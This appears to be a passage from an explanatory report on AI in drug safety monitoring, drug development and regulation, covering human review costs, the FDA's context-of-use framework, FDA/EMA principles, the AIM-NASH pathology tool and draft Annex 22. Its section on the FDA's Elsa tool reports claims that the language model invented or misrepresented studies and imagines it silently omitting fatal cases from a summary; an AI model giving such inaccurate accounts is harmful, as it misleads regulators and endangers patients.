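The best threshold depends on whether a person or software acts on the match. CIOMS explains that an organisation may accept more false matches if a person reviews each pair, but should be more cautious if software automatically removes suspected duplicates before the statistical analysis. If the software wrongly merges two patients with liver injury, the analysis counts only one of them. A missed duplicate makes the ratio too high, but somebody who later reads the reports side by side may notice that the age, hospital and dates match.

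Reviewing every pair flagged by a tool like this isn't realistic, because 545,000 suspected duplicate pairs at two minutes each would take about 18,000 hours. A better tool or a stricter threshold would reduce the number of pairs, and people could then examine the doubtful ones, especially for new drugs with only a few reports. For an old drug with 50,000 reports, a few missed duplicates will hardly change the ratio.

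### How much human review is affordable?

The number of reports has grown as more people take more medicines, and the Covid-19 vaccination campaigns caused a further surge. GSK's database alone holds over 4 million cases from more than two decades, an average of roughly 200,000 a year. If a person spent 15 minutes checking the AI's work on each report, that volume would require 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff.

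That may be worthwhile for a large drug company, but it wouldn't necessarily be the best use of 30 experts. They would spend most of their time on known or minor reactions, such as nausea from a drug whose label already mentions it, and would have less time to investigate a new pattern of liver injury.

Suppose instead that software classifies 20% of the reports as serious. People check all 40,000 of those and a random 5% of the remaining 160,000. This takes 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. The other 23 could evaluate signals, although the company might prefer to cut their jobs to save money. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add.

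The cheaper arrangement depends heavily on the accuracy of the first classification. If 1% of the reports marked "not serious" are in fact serious, there are 1,600 of them, and the 5% sample will contain only about 80. That is enough to estimate the error rate quite accurately, but the other roughly 1,520 serious reports will go unchecked.

Companies could reduce this risk by having people read every report about a drug in its first few years on the market, and every report that mentions liver failure or another serious event, however the software classifies it. A simple word search could find many of the reports of serious events even if the AI model misses them.

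A company also has to decide in advance what it will do if the random sample reveals too many errors. CIOMS suggests that if software fails to recognise serious cases, people could review every report it marks as not serious until the problem is fixed. In this example, that would take more than 3,000 extra hours a month, the work of over 20 people. CIOMS also expects automation to reduce the size and experience of the pharmacovigilance workforce. A company that has let its experienced assessors go may be unable to carry out its backup plan.

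## Developing, manufacturing and authorising medicines

Before it can sell a drug, a company has to decide which molecules to pursue, test the most promising ones in people, manufacture the drug consistently and persuade a regulator to license it. AI outputs now inform decisions at all of these stages.

### Whether to continue a compound

A drug company may start with thousands of molecules and can afford to test only a few in people. Models that predict toxicity help it choose. Suppose it screens 1,000 molecules, 100 of which would damage the liver. The model catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. If the company drops everything the model flags, only 20 of the remaining 830 molecules (2.4%) are toxic, compared with 10% at the start.

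Later tests can still catch those 20, but nobody will look again at the 90 safe molecules the company dropped, so it will never find out if one of them would have been the best drug. To estimate how many good candidates it is losing, the company could test a random sample of the rejected molecules in the laboratory.

At most companies, a team of chemists, biologists and toxicologists recommends whether to continue with a compound, and a committee of senior managers decides, because several projects compete for the same money. A favourable prediction normally justifies only the next experiment. The company tests the compound in cells and then in animals, usually one rodent and one non-rodent species. In the United States, the FDA then has 30 days to examine the results and can block the first human trial before it starts. In the EU, national regulators and ethics committees must approve the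 trial.

Efficacy is harder to predict or check early than toxicity, because tests in cells and animals often don't show whether a drug will help patients. In a 2024 analysis, Jayatunga and colleagues found that molecules discovered with AI succeeded in 80–90% of phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. In phase 2 trials, which give the first real evidence that a drug works, they succeeded about 40% of the time, close to the industry's usual rate. The phase 2 figure is based on very few molecules, but it gives companies no reason to skip phase 2 trials.

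Regulators mostly leave these early choices to companies. The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines treats the risk in drug discovery as generally low, since a poor model mainly harms the company that uses it. That assessment changes if the company later submits a model's prediction as part of the evidence for a drug, for example to justify doing fewer animal studies. A mistake could then harm the volunteers in the first trial.

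### Context of use

A model that predicts liver toxicity could be good enough to choose which molecules to test next but not nearly good enough to replace an animal study. To judge the model, a regulator therefore has to know its context of use, meaning the question it helps to answer, its role in answering that question and the limits on that role.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft framework for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Context of use is central to it. The FDA said in its announcement that it drew on experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The framework excludes drug discovery and office tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

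The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead.

**Step 1** is to define the question. Here, it is which participants are at low enough risk to do without monitoring in hospital.

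**Step 2** is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and that prediction alone will determine who goes home. If the decision also depended on a doctor or a further blood test, the company would have to state that here.

**Step 3** is to assess the model risk, which depends on *model influence* (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and *decision consequence* (the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision). For Drug A, the model risk is high. The influence is high because the decision is based only on the model's output, and the consequence is high because someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment.

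**Step 4** is to plan how to show that the model is credible. The company describes the model, its training data and its likely biases, then tests it on separate data. For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail.

The FDA's example stops at step 3, but invented numbers show how demanding step 4 can be. Suppose 1,200 people took Drug A in earlier trials and 24 of them (2%) had the reaction. The company trains the model on half of the participants and tests it on the other half, which leaves 12 reactions. Even if the model catches all 12, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%, using a 95% confidence limit. To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, the model would have to catch every one of about 59 reactions. That would take nearly 3,000 participants in the test data, more than most companies have at this stage.

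**Step 5** is to carry out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA. **Step 6** is to report the results and any departures from the plan, such as leaving out participants with missing blood tests. Leaving them out matters because the model may have to classify similar people in the new trial.

**Step 7** is to decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can collect more data, test the model more rigorously, change the modelling approach, add safeguards, give the model less influence, or revise or abandon the context of use. Because the test included only 12 reactions, the company might keep everyone in hospital and use the model only to choose who gets the closest monitoring, so that any patient the model missed would still be near a doctor.

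The company might instead propose that a doctor approve each discharge, which would nominally reduce the model's influence. But a doctor who sees only the same laboratory values as the model has little to add and may simply agree with it. The FDA partly anticipates this problem. If the context of use includes a human in the loop, it wants the company to evaluate how the person and the AI perform together, as well as the model alone.

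The guidance doesn't appear to be final. The FDA's website still labelled it a draft, "Not for implementation", in March 2026, and the US health department's database listed it as a draft in July. Even a final version would contain recommendations, so a company could use another approach that satisfies the law.

### Ten principles and a reflection paper

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and EMA jointly released ten principles for AI that generates evidence about medicines. The FDA (2026) described them as a foundation for developing good practice. In brief, they ask that:

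1. AI be human-centric by design;
2. validation and oversight be in proportion to risk;
3. AI meet legal, ethical, technical and other relevant standards;
4. each AI technology have a clear context of use;
5. experts in both the technology and its use be involved throughout;
6. developers document where data came from and what they did to it;
7. developers follow good software practice and use suitable data;
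8. tests cover the complete system, including how people and AI interact;
9. companies monitor the AI and re-evaluate it periodically;
10. users and patients get plain-language information about its performance and limits.

The first principle is a single sentence saying that the development and use of AI should "align with ethical and human-centric values". The EMA document doesn't define these values. A company could reasonably take the sentence to mean that patients' welfare comes before speed, that a person should approve important outputs, or that software should be easy for staff to use. These interpretations can conflict. If human review of a dosing model introduced more errors than it removed, a company would have to choose between keeping the review and protecting patients, and the principle doesn't establish which choice is human-centric.

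The second and eighth principles are more useful because a regulator can ask for evidence on them. For Drug A, the FDA could ask how many high-risk participants doctors sent home after seeing the model's prediction.

The EMA's reflection paper, finalised in September 2024, also calls for a human-centric approach but is more specific. It ties its requirements to how much a system could harm patients and influence a regulatory decision. In a late-stage trial used to decide whether to license a drug, the company should freeze the model before analysing the results. Otherwise it could, even unintentionally, adjust the model until the drug looked effective. The EMA prefers models that people can interpret, but it can accept an opaque one if the company shows that transparent models perform too poorly. Companies that use language models to draft documents should check the text for plausible-sounding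 errors before submitting it.

The reflection paper also makes the company that applies for or holds the licence responsible for showing that its models and data are fit for purpose, and the company can't pass this duty to a software supplier. This answers a question about company accountability that the ten principles leave open, but it doesn't establish how much a particular employee must check.

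### AIM-NASH and the pathologist

The best-documented test of these ideas is AIM-NASH, which the American company PathAI developed to help pathologists score liver biopsies in clinical trials. Its new name is AIM-MASH AI Assist, according to PathAI (2025). The trials concern MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. (Doctors used to call it NASH.)

A pathologist scores a biopsy for fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), swelling of damaged liver cells, or ballooning (0–2), and scarring, or fibrosis (0–4). These scores help determine who can join a trial and whether the drug worked, but pathologists often disagree. In one of the validation studies, pairs of pathologists agreed on the inflammation score only 45% of the time and on the fibrosis score 62% of the time. If one pathologist scores a patient's fibrosis as 3 before treatment and another scores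 it as 2 afterwards, the drug may appear to have worked when the fibrosis has not changed.

PathAI trained the software in two stages. The software first learned to recognise features such as fat and scar tissue from more than 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists. It then learned from ten liver pathologists' scores how to turn those features into scores. The model also estimated each of these ten pathologists' tendency to score high or low, so that its own scores would exclude that tendency.

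#### What the validation found

The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the main validation study, which used 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists set the reference score for each slide, and a third settled any disagreement. The study compared these reference scores with those from individual pathologists working alone and from pathologists who reviewed the AI's output. PathAI also reported how the AI performed without review.

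The figures below are weighted kappas, which measure agreement and give partial credit for near misses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AI with pathologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

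The AI clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. It made almost no difference to accuracy on the other two. Even with AI, agreement on inflammation was only moderate.

The last two columns are nearly identical, so the pathologists' review barely changed how accurate the scores were. The largest difference, for fibrosis, is 0.017, well within the margin of error.

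The workflow helps explain this. A pathologist first checks that the sample is usable, then reviews each score. If the pathologist's own score differs from the AI's by one point, the AI's score stands. If it differs by two points or more, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. In the validation study, pathologists disagreed with the AI by one point on 15–22% of slides, depending on the feature, but by two points on fewer than 2%, so they could change very few scores.

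In a phase 3 trial of resmetirom, a drug for MASH, one of the two main measures of success was an improvement in fibrosis of at least one stage, so a one-point difference in scoring can matter a great deal. If the AI scores a patient's fibrosis as 3 before treatment and 2 afterwards, the patient can count as a success even if the pathologist thinks the fibrosis is still at 3.

A good argument for this rule is that much of the inconsistency the software removes would return if each pathologist could move every score by a point. The individual pathologists in this study were also no closer to the reference scores than the AI was, so there is little reason to think their one-point corrections would help on average. But the rule makes the pathologist's role narrower than it sounds in the FDA's (2025) description of pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". Causal power is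 one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, and pathologists have little of it over most of the scores they sign.

Pathologists contribute more by recognising biopsies that the software shouldn't score. The software may not recognise an unfamiliar artefact on the slide, tissue from another organ or a sample with too little liver, and PathAI relies on the pathologist to notice these. This division of labour is sensible, but the kappas measure only the scores, so they are little evidence of how well pathologists do this part of the job.

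#### Agreement, and the cases it can hide

Pathologists who reviewed the same slide with AI agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.906 to 1, compared with below zero to about 0.73 without AI. Consistent scoring makes it easier to see whether a drug works. But pathologists who accept the same output will agree even when it is wrong.

The software had more trouble distinguishing mild fibrosis. For separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the kappa was 0.497 with AI and 0.539 without it, and the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy. With AI, pathologists correctly identified more patients at stages 2 and 3, but were also more likely to put other patients in that group. A trial limited to stages 2 and 3 could therefore enrol more ineligible patients. Fewer than 1% of the validation slides had no fibrosis, and all the validation data were generated in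 the United States, so the software's performance in other groups is less certain.

PathAI also applied the AI alone to finished trials. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the AI's scores showed a statistically significant benefit and the pathologist's did not. In a trial of semaglutide, the AI found a clearer relationship between dose and response, but a smaller effect at the lower doses. The EMA was reassured that the results moved in both directions, which suggests that the software doesn't simply favour drugs. Still, the choice of scorer determined whether the main result of the pegbelfermin trial was positive, and the AI's clearer results were not necessarily more accurate.

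#### What the regulators qualified

In February 2025, the EMA's human medicines committee adopted an opinion qualifying an AI tool for phase 2 and 3 trials of MASH, the first time the EMA had qualified an AI-based method. Drug companies can use the tool to select patients and measure results. Under the context of use, a single central pathologist must accept or reject each score, and slides must be scanned on one specified scanner model. The FDA followed on 8 December 2025 with its first qualification of an AI tool for drug development. It based its decision on evidence that pathologists using AI agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

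Many trials now use a panel of pathologists rather than an individual, and a panel is harder for AI-assisted scoring to match. In an exploratory analysis, consensus scores from a group of pathologists were slightly closer to the reference than AI-assisted scores, though the difference was within the agreed margin. A company that replaces its panel with one pathologist using AIM-NASH may save time and money without getting more accurate scores.

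The EMA's qualification covers only the current, locked version. A company that uses a modified version has to document every change when it applies for a licence, and a major change may require a new qualification. The EMA also advises companies to check whether a drug's measured effect depends on whether a person or the AI scored the slides, because people score the rejected slides while the AI scores most of the others. It concedes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage the gradual loss of accuracy that can affect AI models.

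### Checking vials, and the draft Annex 22

AI does more repetitive work in manufacturing than in clinical trials, and factories have long tested the people who do such work. In the FDA's second hypothetical example, a camera and an AI model check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and staff separately measure the volume in a sample from each batch. An underfilled vial could lead to a wrong dose, so the decision consequence is high. But because these measurements provide other evidence, the FDA considers the model's influence low and the overall model risk medium.

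The sample is better at catching some kinds of error than others. If a machine underfills a whole batch, a sample of 50 vials will reveal it. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled at random, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including even one, so it adds almost no protection against vials that the camera misses. A company should show that a second check can find the model's likely errors before using that check to justify a lower risk rating for the model.

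In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft annex on AI in manufacturing (Annex 22) to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It took comments until 7 October 2025. The draft is not binding, and the limits described here could change in the final text.

For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data, the draft allows only models that are *static*, meaning they don't keep learning while in use, and *deterministic*, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The vial model could qualify even if it gives a confidence score, such as 93%, as long as the same image always produces the same answer. Generative AI, including language models, would be unsuitable for these critical uses.

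These limits make a model easier to test because the model used in the factory behaves like the one that passed testing. But a deterministic model can be consistently wrong, for example by missing the same hairline crack every time. The limits also rule out some models that might perform better. A manufacturer could still retrain the vial model on new defects, but would have to test the new version before using it.

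The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To meet this requirement, a factory must know how many bad vials its human inspectors miss. The draft asks companies to keep test data separate from training data, and to consider having the software report "undecided" when its confidence is low so that a person can look at the vial.

The draft permits language models in less critical work if trained staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it has to define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output.

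That monitoring requirement is better than most rules on human oversight in medicine because it doesn't assume that the reviewer is reliable. It also builds on existing practice. Under the EU's rules for sterile medicines, people who inspect vials by eye have to requalify at least once a year using samples with known defects, and the test has to take line speed and fatigue into account. A company could use the same method to test people who review an AI system's decisions, although pharmacists who have thirty seconds to check a dose rarely face such a test.

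The FDA likewise expects a manufacturer to monitor its models after launch, decide in advance what will trigger retesting, and summarise these plans when it applies for a licence.

### Regulators' own AI

The FDA's seven steps apply to evidence that companies produce, not to Elsa, a language model tool that the FDA gave its own staff in June 2025. The agency said employees could use Elsa to summarise side effects, compare drug labels, speed up the review of trial plans and choose which factories to inspect.

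In July 2025, CNN reported that some current and former FDA officials said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Staff also described wrong answers to factual questions, such as how many drugs of a certain kind are authorised for children. Employees said they had to double-check Elsa's work, which reduced the time it saved. These accounts came from individuals, most of them anonymous, so they don't show how often Elsa was wrong.

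The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that he hadn't heard those particular concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. In December 2025, the FDA announced that it was also giving employees AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks, again for voluntary use and with human oversight.

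Because using Elsa is voluntary, a sceptical reviewer can ignore it, but this does not stop another reviewer from trusting it too much. Some of the reported errors are also harder to catch than others. A reviewer can discover an invented study by looking it up, but if Elsa summarises 40 cases of liver injury and leaves out the two fatal ones, the summary may look sound, and the reviewer will notice the omission only by going back to the cases.

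The FDA could apply its own framework to Elsa. The question might be which serious side effects an application reports, and the context of use might be writing a first draft that a medical reviewer checks against the data. The agency could then run Elsa on old applications that reviewers had already summarised, and count what Elsa left out. It could also give reviewers some summaries with deliberate omissions to see how many they notice. Publishing the results would let companies and patients judge whether the FDA meets the standard it proposes for others.

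In September 2024, the EMA and Europe's national regulators published advice that their staff should protect confidential data when using language models, think critically about the outputs and cross-check them. The advice is sound but, like the FDA's assurance about human oversight, it depends on staff having enough time to follow it.

People still decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. At the FDA, specialists in fields such as medicine, statistics and toxicology write separate reviews, and a senior official signs the approval. For an entirely new drug, that official is usually the head of an office. In the EU's centralised system, two members of the EMA's human medicines committee lead the assessment, the committee votes, and the European Commission issues the licence. None of these people can reread all the trial data. The official who signs relies on the specialists' reviews,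 so if a specialist accepted a summary that omitted two deaths, the official may sign without knowing about them.
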